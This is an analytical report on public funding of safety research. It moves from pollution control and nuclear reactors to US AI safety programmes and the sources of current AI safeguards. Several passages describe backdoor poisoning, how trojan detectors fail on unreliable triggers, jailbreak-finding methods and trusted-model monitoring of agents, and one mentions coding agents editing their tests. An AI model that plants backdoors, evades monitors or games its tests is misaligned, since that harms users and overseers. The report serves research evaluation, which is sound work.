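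Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, tried to separate the effect of the research money from the effect of the rules. They measured invention with two sets of patents. For the first set, they asked the patent examiner responsible for the technology which categories he searched, and took every patent in them. For the second, they searched titles and abstracts and removed irrelevant results.

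They then tested how well each influence explained the yearly number of patents. For regulation, they used a variable for each major law or rule, which they switched on while inventors were likely to be responding to it and off again afterwards. They also included a serious but unsuccessful attempt to pass a stricter law in 1987. In a separate calculation, they used yearly public spending on research. The share of variation that each explains is

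R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² ÷ Σ(actual − average)²

An R² of 1 means the calculation predicts every year's patents exactly, and an R² of 0 means it does no better than guessing the average each time.

| Collection | Patents | Explained by rules | Explained by public research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent office categories, 1887–1997 | 2,681 | 39% | 4% |
| Titles and abstracts, 1975–1996 | 1,237 | 64% | Negligible |

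These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. Several on-off variables will usually fit a jagged line better than one series of spending figures. The spending data also leave out the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company that did a lot of the research with its own money. Patents mostly record what companies hoped to sell, so they can miss solutions that a public laboratory published for everyone to use.

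The timing of the patents is more convincing. Until 1967, inventors filed no more than four a year, despite federal research and two weak clean-air laws. After Congress required national air-quality standards in 1970, the number never fell below 76. In 1979, a new rule required new coal plants to remove 70% to 90% of their potential sulphur emissions. Cleaning coal before burning it could remove less than 30%. Patents for coal cleaning then fell sharply, evidently because most inventors did not want to work on a technique that could no longer satisfy the rules by itself.

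Research and regulation also depended on each other, which the calculation cannot measure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to base its 1971 standard for new plants on adequately demonstrated technology, and power companies argued in court that scrubbers did not qualify. In 1972, the EPA funded three 10-megawatt prototype scrubbers at the Shawnee power plant. It greatly increased its research in the mid-1970s, partly because it feared the standard would not survive repeated lawsuits, and public spending peaked in 1975. Much of this research existed because of the rule and helped to defend it.

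Chemical deposits blocked the early scrubbers within days, and workers sometimes broke up the deposits with jackhammers or dynamite. Power companies improved the scrubbers largely by using them. Taylor and colleagues found that each doubling of the electricity generated with wet limestone scrubbers reduced operating costs to 83% of their previous level. Building costs halved over about twenty years, and by 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95% of the sulphur dioxide.

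The government also helped operators learn from one another by sponsoring a regular conference for power companies, equipment makers and scientists from 1973. The experts whom Taylor and colleagues interviewed agreed that it had been essential. Before the late 1970s, only 20% of co-author links in the conference papers were between different types of organisation, but that share rose substantially after the 1979 rule. Because a conference costs very little compared with a power plant, this may have been some of the best-spent money in the effort.

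The form of the rule affected what inventors tried to improve. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, used data on individual plants and found that patents from before 1990 mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run, while patents from the 1990s also made them remove more pollution. By then, companies could trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide, so a plant that cut its emissions further could sell the permits it no longer needed. This is hard to reconcile fully with the 95% removal rate that scrubbers had already reached by 1989. Popp's explanation is still plausible, because a plant that only has to meet a fixed standard has little reason to pay for an invention that exceeds it.

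Without government-funded research, the rules would probably still have led American companies to buy scrubbers, since the basic technique was decades old. But courts might have weakened the standard, and operators would have taken longer to solve the same problems. The record before 1967 suggests that funding research without the rules would have changed very little.

### The navy's reactor

In the early years of civilian nuclear power, several designs seemed possible, and gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate. Most of the world instead adopted light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. According to *Pressuring light water*, an article in Nuclear Engineering International, the reasons for this choice had little to do with the technology. The article draws on Robin Cowan's 1990 study of how nuclear power became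 locked in to one design.

Cowan traced the light-water reactor's advantage to the US Navy, which wanted it for submarines and developed it intensively. Admiral Hyman Rickover's naval team then adapted a reactor planned for an aircraft carrier to build America's first nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design* reports that the station was running less than four years after construction began in 1954. Companies that wanted to sell reactors could start from a working design and engineers trained to work on it.

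An early technology can stay ahead of a better one if costs fall with experience. Suppose that the first reactor of one type costs 100 and each doubling of the number built reduces the cost to 83% of its previous level, as happened with scrubbers' operating costs. After 16 reactors, the next would cost about 47. A rival design that starts at 90 and improves just as quickly would be cheaper in the long run, but no power company would pay 90 for the first one when it could buy the established design for 47. Real reactors followed this pattern only loosely, and American construction costs rose during the 1970s. Experienced staff, established suppliers and regulations written for light-water reactors probably did more than falling costs to keep out competitors.

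The choice of light-water reactors determined which safety problems engineers had to solve. Just after a large reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces about 6% or 7% of its normal heat, which is around 200 megawatts. A light-water reactor packs its fuel into a small core, which suits a submarine, but the core can melt within hours if the water stops flowing. Safety research therefore concentrated on pumps, backup power and emergency cooling. Some gas-cooled designs spread the heat through a larger core that can cool without pumps, but this makes the reactor bulkier.

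*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light-water reactors kept engineers from developing safer ones even after severe accidents. That is partly right, but the alternatives had their own dangers. The graphite in some reactors can burn, as can the liquid sodium that cools some fast reactors. Engineers have also designed light-water reactors that can cool themselves for days without pumps. Dependence on light-water reactors made other kinds much harder to introduce, but engineers still had plenty of room to improve the existing design.

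More public money did not easily reverse the choice. The US government spent well over $1bn on a sodium-cooled reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, before Congress stopped funding it in 1983. Without the navy's programme, the United States might have built more gas-cooled reactors, as Britain did, though nobody can know whether they would have been safer. The navy shaped civilian safety research for the next half-century without planning to, and a funder looking only at safety budgets would have missed its influence.

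### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers traditionally designed reactors to withstand a list of specified accidents, above all a sudden break in the largest cooling pipe. They could show that a reactor would withstand each accident on the list, but not how likely a worse accident was. In 1972, the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started a study to estimate that likelihood. Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at MIT, led the work, which took about 70 person-years and cost around $4m. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over regulation from the Atomic Energy Commission, published the result in October 1975.

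The study established probabilistic risk assessment as a method for whole reactors. Analysts start with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and draw an event tree showing what happens if each safety system works or fails. For each system they draw a fault tree, which traces a failure back to the failed parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They then multiply the probabilities along each path through the event tree and add up the results for the paths that end in a melted core.

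Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and either of two pumps can keep the core cool. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in 10,000, so the reactor loses its cooling once in 10 million years. Now suppose a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both, such as a fire in shared cables. Both pumps then fail about one time in 1,000, and the reactor loses its cooling about once in 1 million years. An AI developer would face the same problem if it used two copies of one model to check each other.

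Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. The team also found that small leaks, routine equipment faults and operators' mistakes were important sources of risk, although safety research had focused on the largest pipes.

Critics attacked the study's data, its treatment of failures with a shared cause, and its summary, which compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from meteorites. They had a recent example of such failures from March 1975, when a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled several safety systems. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and that the summary described the findings poorly. But the group considered the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. In January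 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable.

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began with a routine fault. A valve then stuck open, and operators misread the resulting leak. This was good evidence for the study's view of where danger came from, but it cast some doubt on the study's estimate of how likely a core melt was. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years, so the estimate implied a less than 5% chance of a core melt by then.

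Official inquiries into the accident encouraged wider use of probabilistic risk assessment. In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked every operator to search its plants for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all used the method. In 1995, 20 years after the $4m study, the commission adopted a policy of using the method throughout its regulation wherever the data were good enough.

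Someone would probably have developed the method without the study. American engineers had drawn fault trees for missiles in the early 1960s, and in 1967 the British engineer F. R. Farmer had proposed judging reactors by the probability of accidents. But applying these ideas to an entire reactor was expensive, and a company that did so might have produced an alarming estimate of its own product's risk. Public money paid for an analysis that outsiders could read and criticise, and their criticism improved later assessments.

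### Research that changed little

These three cases were chosen, so they cannot show how often public safety research succeeds. Historians tend to write about research that succeeded, and all three cases come from one country. To estimate a success rate, an evaluator would need a list of programmes drawn up before their outcomes were known.

The EPA's research in the 1980s on cheaper scrubbers did little for the existing American power plants it was meant to help. The scrubbers used dry methods, such as injecting a powder that absorbs sulphur dioxide. Like many private inventors, the agency expected Congress to pass an acid rain law that would create a large market for them. But the 1990 law set overall limits and let companies trade permits, and most companies found it cheaper to burn low-sulphur coal at many plants and put conventional wet scrubbers on a few. The expected market did not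 appear, and the EPA largely ended its programme after 1992. Dry scrubbers did find some customers elsewhere.

Public research can also show that an idea does not work well enough. The FAA spent years on a fuel additive meant to prevent fireballs in survivable crashes. In December 1984, the FAA and NASA tested it by crashing a remote-controlled Boeing 720 in the California desert, and the aircraft burst into flames. The FAA never required the additive. The funding produced no new safety technique, but it probably saved airlines from having to buy an additive that did not work well enough.

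| Case | How research and demand combined | Probable result without the public research | What the case supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-shear detection | Research ran alongside a rule that later accepted its results | Training and reactive alarms, with predictive radar arriving later | A rule can start with existing equipment and leave room for something better |
| Wet scrubbers | Rules created the market, and research helped to defend and improve the technique | Scrubbers still spread, but more slowly and perhaps under weaker rules | Demand can drive invention more strongly than research spending does |
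| Light-water reactors | Military funding chose the design before a civilian market existed | Possibly more gas-cooled reactors, with unknown effects on safety | Early funding for other purposes can limit later safety options |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A public study came first, and regulators adopted the method widely after an accident | A similar method, probably later and less open to criticism | A small grant can create a lasting method, but adoption may take decades |
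| Dry scrubbers for existing plants | Research anticipated a market that a new law then removed | Little difference to American power plants | Good research can fail if the expected demand never comes |

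## What earlier government AI programmes produced and who paid for today's techniques

The US government's early AI safety programmes, like the EPA's dry scrubbers, had few buyers waiting for their results. DARPA paid for research on explaining AI decisions, on resisting deception and on autonomous vehicles. IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, looked for backdoors hidden in AI models. NSF and charitable donors paid for work on safe learning systems. Four of the five programmes began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and the fifth began months later, so their records also show what happens to public research when the technology changes while the work is under way.

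A second way to judge public funding is to find out who paid for the research behind the safety techniques that frontier developers use in 2026.

### Explainable AI

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the website of XAITK, the software toolkit that the programme produced. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the aim as systems that people can understand and "appropriately" trust. Accepting every recommendation is as much of a problem for an analyst as ignoring them all.

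DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4m for the programme in fiscal 2018, $18.8m in 2019 and a request for $26.1m in 2020. These three years total $62m and leave out the programme's first and last years.

When the programme was being planned, the models that predicted best were usually the hardest to explain. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 presentation by Turek, one of the programme's managers, lists three ways round this. Some teams altered deep networks so that they learned features a person could recognise. Others used models with a more readable structure, and a third group treated the network as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour.

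The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. A researcher guided 1,900 of them, and the rest worked alone, often online. People preferred systems that explained themselves, but the explanations improved their decisions only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong, but they could also make people perform worse by giving them too much to think about.

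In one study, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained an algorithm's diagnosis of a collapsed lung by showing radiologists similar images from its training data. The radiologists then predicted the algorithm's answer more accurately than the patient's actual condition. That would be a poor result for a diagnostic aid, but being able to predict an AI system's answers is close to what its supervisor needs, which is to know when the system will go wrong.

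Some of the work also raised accuracy, and a method called guided zoom is a mild and harmless example of this capability spillover. It checked whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and improved the classifier's accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird species and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft types.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2016), DARPA promised that its programme would end with a library of software, and it did. The programme's managers concluded in a retrospective article that there was no universal solution, because a developer, a soldier and a regulator need different explanations. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes how the software toolkit moved into a Pentagon programme for testing AI. Kitware's tools produce heat maps that show which parts of an image influenced a classifier most.

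Most interpretability work at frontier developers in 2026 looks for meaningful features inside language models instead of producing heat maps over photographs, which are little help in understanding why a coding agent edited its tests. DARPA's experiments with people remain more useful than its software, because interpretability researchers still seldom check whether an explanation leads its reader to a better decision. DARPA paid to test this on a scale that few university groups could afford.

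### GARD

DARPA opened its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme to applicants in 2019. Turek explained the programme in 2024 with the example of a sticker that can make an image classifier mistake a tank for a school bus. By 2019, researchers had proposed dozens of attacks and defences, but most defences worked only against the attack they were designed for. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading conference and broke six completely and one partly.

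DARPA's GARD programme was supposed to produce defences against whole classes of attack and a theory of why models are so easy to fool. Under the original call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, several teams would work on theory and defences, and a single team would run the evaluation. This division was sensible because researchers who invent a defence have little reason to look hard for attacks that defeat it.

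The evaluators built Armory, a testbed in which researchers could run any defence against the same set of attacks and realistic scenarios. DARPA's *GARD* lists three other public products: a set of photographs of printed stickers that confuse object detectors, a collection of deliberately simple defences from Google on which researchers can practise their attacks, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. The toolbox already existed and DARPA says that GARD was working to "mature" it, so the programme can be credited with improving it but not with inventing it.

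DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon asked for $10m for DARPA's GARD programme in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, when the work was due to be finished. Some of the tools went to the Pentagon's central AI office. Turek called the defences state of the art, but DARPA's summary includes no figure for how much harder they made it to fool models.

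A standard test gives some idea of progress in the field as a whole. It uses small photographs and lets the attacker change every pixel by up to about 3% of its range. In 2017, Aleksander Madry and colleagues at MIT trained a classifier that still got about 46% of the photographs right. In 2024, a team at the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reached 74% against a stronger attack. The team estimated that people would get about 90%. Many laboratories contributed to this improvement, and there is no good way to work out GARD's share.

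The problem has since shifted from stickers to jailbreak prompts, which also exploit a model's sensitivity to odd inputs. An attacker can write anything in a prompt, so there is no equivalent of a 3% limit. Although GARD's defences for image classifiers do not transfer directly, its practice of testing each defence against an attacker who knows how it works still applies, and developers now pay outsiders to attack their models for the same reason.

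### Assured Autonomy

Safety engineers traditionally certify a machine before it enters service on the assumption that it will not change afterwards, which is false for a vehicle that keeps learning. In January 2020, DARPA complained that machine learning was inherently unpredictable and lacked the mathematics needed to guarantee correct behaviour. Its answer was "continual assurance", which SRI's *DARPA Assured Autonomy* describes as provisional evidence that engineers produce at the design stage, then monitor and update while the system is in use.

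A small aircraft might steer along a taxiway using a camera and a neural network. Engineers might prove that the steering never exceeds a safe angle, but they cannot prove that the network will recognise the centre line in fog. They would add a monitor that detects when the images stop resembling the training data and hands control to a simpler program that brakes. The safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft is safe enough, would rest partly on the proof and partly on the monitor.

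DARPA budgeted $15.7m for the programme in fiscal 2018 and $17.5m in 2019, and asked for $25.6m in 2020, about $59m in all. SRI's share was $2.02m. Teams applied their methods to challenge problems based on autonomous vehicles of interest to the military. DARPA does not seem to have published a retrospective with overall results, so this is the hardest of its three programmes to judge.

Some of the tools lasted, including Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere built it partly with DARPA money. A common test for such programs is a set of networks that generate collision-avoidance instructions for aircraft. Each network has only 300 internal units, and the property to prove is clear, for example that the aircraft turns away from an intruder approaching from a certain direction. A chatbot has billions of parameters, and nobody has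 written an equally clear rule for what counts as helping someone build a weapon.

Surrounding an unreliable component with monitors looks more useful for frontier models than the proofs do. Developers now use this method to supervise AI agents, although they may have developed it without DARPA's help.

### TrojAI

A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when it receives a particular signal. For example, an attacker could add pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square on them to a public dataset and label them as speed limit signs. A model trained on the dataset would pass every ordinary test but misread any stop sign with a yellow square. A buyer who receives only the finished model cannot check the training data for these pictures.

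IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. Teams had to decide whether a finished model contained a backdoor, given only the model itself. In a second phase, from 2022, they also had to remove the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) was written by the programme's own managers, evaluators and research teams. The programme's cost is not public, because IARPA's budget is classified.

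NIST trained hundreds of models, planted backdoors in some of them and kept the test models secret. Each team submitted a detector that ran on NIST's computers, and a public leaderboard showed the scores. The challenges began with image classification in 2020 and moved on to language, object detection, malware and game-playing agents. The release of Meta's LLaMA models in 2023 let the evaluators add large language models. They trained 209 models while preparing a single round in April 2024.

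The main score was the probability that a detector would rate a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

Most successful detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. It is fast, but in a large model the traces of a backdoor become too faint to find. Trigger inversion works backwards from the misbehaviour. For each wrong answer that an attacker might want, the detector searches for a change δ to the input that minimises

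average error in producing that answer + λ × size of δ

where λ sets how strongly the search prefers small changes. Almost any picture of a stop sign will become a speed limit if the detector alters enough of it. If a tiny patch does the job on every picture, the model probably has a backdoor.

Trigger inversion did best in the competition, but it is harder with text. LLaMA 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments, so there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-fragment triggers. Detectors use shortcuts to avoid trying them all, but these help little if the trigger is an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a phrase.

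Four teams had perfect scores in the April 2024 language model round. However, the triggers were fixed phrases, and NIST had included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four winning detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. An unreliable backdoor may still be useful to an attacker, because one that works 10% of the time has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of working at least once in 20 independent attempts.

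Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, and an earlier round was more encouraging. The median detector's score fell by less than 0.05 in that round when the evaluators switched to weaker backdoors in models that answer questions about a text.

Detectors also raised false alarms on clean models. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake this shortcut for sabotage. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural" trojans and point out that attackers can exploit them too. Sabotage detectors could therefore also find ordinary safety defects, a use IARPA had not planned.

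TrojAI also borrowed from Explainable AI. According to Turek, as of September 2020 a person using one of DARPA's explanation tools identified poisoned classifiers better than the automated detectors did. The same work showed that approximate copies of a trigger could set off the backdoor, so someone other than the original attacker could use it.

Late in the programme, the evaluators tried newer interpretability methods. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features, on one clean model and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They could not find a feature for the backdoor, because the two models differed even on harmless text. Simpler detectors trained on labelled examples worked better, often in the early and middle layers. But these detectors need examples of the backdoor being triggered, which a buyer would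 not have.

Reese and colleagues describe the programme's limits. Detectors tended to overfit to each round and needed a lot of work before they could handle a different kind of model. Methods for removing backdoors reduced the danger but did not guarantee that a model was clean. Fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped. The programme did not test reasoning models, agents, or models with more than about seven billion parameters. The report describes large language models as an "unsolved security challenge".

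Later research justifies the concern. In experiments led by Anthropic in 2024, ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models were no safer, although they were trained on far more clean text.

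Of the five programmes, TrojAI probably paid for the most research that would not otherwise have happened. Research on detecting sabotaged models was new in 2019. A company has some reason to check the models it buys, but little reason to train hundreds of sabotaged ones for others to practise on. The intelligence agencies wanted to detect sabotage in models they used themselves, but everybody who downloads a free model has the same problem.

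### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF published its call for proposals for the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. In the first round, NSF invested $10.9m in 11 projects, or about $1m each. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5m grant to the programme. If that was the only charitable money and NSF spent the full $20m it had advertised, the government paid three-quarters of the total.

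Only two of the 11 project descriptions are mainly about generative AI. A Harvard team wanted mathematical assurances that models like ChatGPT would behave as intended, and a team from UCLA and Illinois proposed to verify systems that generate sequences such as text. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or the learning methods behind them. A University of Virginia team, for example, planned to generate rare but realistic traffic situations, find those in which self-driving software fails, and improve the software until it handles them.

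Applicants probably stayed close to what they already knew, as Myers's study of NIH would suggest, especially since they had less than three months before the first deadline. Many knew control engineering and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Their projects may be excellent, and self-driving cars need to be safe, but a donor worried about advanced general-purpose AI probably hoped for more research on it.

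The projects had no common test, and there appears to be no published evaluation of the whole programme. NSF took a second set of proposals in January 2024 and has since archived the call. It is also too early to judge the people the programme trained, since a doctoral student who started on one of the first grants would not normally have finished by the end of 2026.

| Programme | Period | Known money | How researchers tested the work | What remains |
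|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2017–2021 | $62m budgeted or requested for fiscal 2018–2020 | Experiments with 12,700 people | Toolkit in a Pentagon testing programme |
| GARD | Call in 2019, due to end in fiscal 2024 | $10m requested for fiscal 2024 | Attacks in a shared testbed | Public testbed, attack library and datasets |
| Assured Autonomy | In the budget from fiscal 2018 | $59m budgeted or requested for fiscal 2018–2020 | Challenge problems with autonomous vehicles | Verification tools and monitoring methods |
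| TrojAI | 2020–2024, final report in 2026 | Classified | Secret test models at NIST | Public datasets and detection methods |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Calls in 2023 and 2024 | $10.9m in the first round | No common test | Separate university projects |

The two DARPA programmes with three years of figures each averaged about $20m a year, twice the yearly budget of the US centre at NIST. None of the five AI programmes seems to have produced a named technique that frontier developers now rely on. DARPA's HACMS, by comparison, had Boeing as a user from the start. The AI programmes mostly produced tests, datasets and software for researchers, which are useful but easy to overlook when tracing a safeguard's origins.

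### From today's safeguards back to the funders

Frontier developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it and what safeguards it has. The 2026 cards cover training on human preferences, studying the model's internal features, adversarial training and testing, filtering inputs and outputs, testing for dangerous capabilities, and monitoring agents. University researchers usually name their funders at the end of a paper. Companies fund the work their own staff do.

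Training on human preferences took its modern form in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which was better. From about 900 such answers, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The method gives each clip a score r and assumes that

chance of preferring A to B = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If one behaviour scores one point more than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The training program adjusts the scores to fit people's choices, then rewards the robot for behaviour that scores well. Companies now use much the same method with written answers.

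OpenAI was a non-profit at the time and DeepMind belonged to Google, so no government grant paid directly for this step. But Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained software agents with human feedback almost a decade earlier at the University of Texas, in a laboratory supported by NSF and DARPA, among others. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 while working at a public agricultural research station in Virginia, and one of their examples compared the taste of pork from pigs on different diets.

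Sparse autoencoders have a similar history. In 1996, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a program to describe nature photographs using as few elements as possible. The elements it learned resembled the edges that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The National Institute of Mental Health, part of NIH, supported both researchers. In autumn 2023, two groups used the same principle to find features in language models. Trenton Bricken and colleagues worked at Anthropic. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues had support from charitable funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and received model credits from OpenAI.

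Public money is more visible in adversarial work. Madry and colleagues, whose training method became the standard defence for image classifiers, thanked NSF, Google and the Sloan Foundation. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues published a program that automatically finds nonsensical-looking strings that make a chatbot break its rules. They acknowledged DARPA, the Air Force, the Army and NSF, and ran many of their experiments on computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

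The filters came from a company, Anthropic, where Mrinank Sharma and colleagues described "constitutional classifiers" in January 2025. These are small models that check what goes into and comes out of a larger one. Another model produces their training examples, guided by a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

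Companies and nonprofits have both developed tests for dangerous capabilities. Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early set in 2024 that covered persuasion, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI led the work on WMDP, the benchmark of knowledge useful for weapons. In 2023, Redwood Research, which is funded largely by charitable grants, set out a method for monitoring agents. A weaker but trusted model rates how suspicious each piece of a stronger model's code is, and people inspect the most suspicious pieces.

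| Technique | Early research on the modern form | Who paid | Older public support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | NSF and DARPA, for Stone's laboratory |
| Features inside the model | Bricken and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, charitable funders | NIH, for Olshausen and Field |
| Adversarial training | Madry and colleagues, 2017 | NSF, Google, Sloan Foundation | Already public in part |
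| Automated search for jailbreaks | Zou and colleagues, 2023 | DARPA, Air Force, Army, NSF, with charitable computing | Already public in large part |
| Input and output filters | Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Anthropic | Not traced |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Phuong and colleagues, WMDP, 2024 | Google DeepMind, Center for AI Safety, Scale AI | Not traced |
| Monitoring of agents | Redwood Research, 2023 | Charitable funders | Not traced |

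Public grants directly supported the modern form of only two of the seven techniques, both adversarial. For two others, governments had paid for earlier work that the inventors built on. Companies and charities paid for most of the final step, making the idea work on a large language model, which is consistent with the problem of access.

The list is small and somewhat arbitrary. Choosing different founding papers would change several rows. System cards include only the techniques that developers decided to use, so a good government-funded test that every company ignored would not appear here.

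### Inspect and other work by public staff

This kind of table leaves out Inspect, free software for testing AI models that the UK AI Security Institute released in May 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, chooses how the model may attempt them, and defines how to score the result. To test hacking ability, for instance, Inspect can give a model a sealed-off computer with a known weakness, let it type commands, and check whether it has found a secret file. Anyone can rerun the test on another model by changing one setting.

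METR, a non-profit group that evaluates frontier models, built its own software for such tests before moving to Inspect, the British government's tool. The US centre at NIST has also used Inspect to evaluate models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Testers would have had software to use without the British government, but sharing one tool saves them from each maintaining their own and makes it easier to check one another's results. A developer could have published an equally good tool, but its rivals might have hesitated to depend on it.

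The institute needed Inspect for its own work, so the software had a committed user from the start. That may explain why it spread more easily than some grant-funded tools.

Government staff can also improve a technique they did not invent. Anthropic let experts from the British and American institutes attack its filters, and said in September 2025 that one of their jailbreaks had led it to restructure its safeguards. Tracing the filters' funders through Sharma's paper would miss this contribution, because it came after publication.

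### What an acknowledgement can show

Madry and colleagues thanked NSF, Google and the Sloan Foundation without saying what each had paid for or what they would have done without that funding. Google might have paid for everything, or the NSF grant might have let Madry choose the subject in the first place. University researchers also have to name their public funders, however small the grant, while company staff have no reason to mention their salaries. A count of acknowledgements therefore does not show how the money was divided.

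The history of some techniques suggests that many would have arrived without the funding they received, though not necessarily as soon or in a form that everyone could read. The two groups that found features in language models published within about three weeks of each other, so neither Anthropic's money nor the charities' was indispensable. Ernst Zermelo proposed the formula for preferences in 1929 to rank chess players, more than two decades before Bradley and Terry applied it to comparisons of pork.

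The pork example also shows that tracing a technique to its origins can easily give governments too much credit, since the US government did not fund that work in 1952 to make chatbots safer. Old grants like this are good evidence for funding science broadly, because nobody could have predicted the use, but they are no evidence that an agency can choose which safety techniques get developed.

Funding acknowledgements show almost nothing about the expertise that people take from one employer to another. An NSF grant for promising young professors supported Madry's work, and in 2023 he went to OpenAI to lead its work on catastrophic risks. He took his experience of attacking and defending models with him, but a system card has no place to record who paid for it. People also move from companies to government. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute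 in 2024, bringing expertise that OpenAI had partly paid for.

No one knows how much of the industry's skill comes from publicly funded training. Many safety researchers at frontier developers have doctorates, and governments fund much of doctoral education in computer science. But Chris Olah, who started Anthropic's interpretability team, has no university degree. An evaluator could learn a lot by asking the staff of a few safety teams who paid for their training, what they worked on during it, and whether they would have entered the field without it.

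## How current programmes choose what to fund

A public funder must choose which safety techniques to fund years before it can know who will use them or which companies will hire the people who developed them. Three current programmes have published enough of their questions and rules to show how they choose. AI Forge, in the United States, specifies the problems and leaves the methods open. Safeguarded AI, in Britain, requires one method, mathematical proof, and lets researchers suggest what to prove. The Alignment Project, also British, sets a broad goal and invites researchers from almost any discipline to work on it.

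### AI Forge

The White House chose AI Forge's subjects in America's AI Action Plan of July 2025, when it told DARPA to work with NSF and the US centre at NIST on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Kraprayoon had already proposed a consortium led by DARPA and NSF a month earlier.

In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of over 15 defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. According to DARPA's *AI Forge*, the participants agreed on the challenges that DARPA published in June, five under each subject. DARPA's list of participants includes no universities, although universities are meant to do the research.

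The challenges are open questions. One is how to identify the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions, so that an operator can predict what the model will do under stress. Another is how an investigator who cannot see inside the model could find the cause when an AI agent fails only after a long series of steps. An army that buys its AI from a company may well be in that position. The control challenges broadly concern keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set. Under adversarial robustness, DARPA wants models that can withstand poisoned training data, and warns that a small, constant number of files may be enough for an attack, as Anthropic and its partners found in 2025.

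Most of these questions would also interest a hospital. The challenge on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data while in service, most clearly reflects DARPA's own needs. An enemy could feed such a model misleading data for months. A civilian regulator might first have asked whether anyone should use continual learning, but DARPA judges that the military benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to make it secure.

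DARPA says companies neglect these problems because solving them offers no immediate commercial payoff. It hopes to reduce the technical risk until companies fund the research themselves, which would be crowding in. But DARPA also tells companies that they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI and draw on the best university talent. If eight companies agree that a problem is important, officials should ask each company how much it already spends on that problem.

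DARPA started by asking universities what they could do. Its *AI Forge Program* (2026) offered $750,000 to $3m or more for projects of up to a year. It told universities not to respond if they would not share intellectual property, and warned that company representatives might read the responses. Nearly 130 universities responded within the three weeks allowed.

Selection then takes several steps, which GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out:

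1. A university submits one proposal, with a five-page summary, on one challenge.
2. Riverside Research, the non-profit that administers the programme, passes the proposals to a Governing Council.
3. The council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners.
4. Riverside negotiates a contract with each winner.
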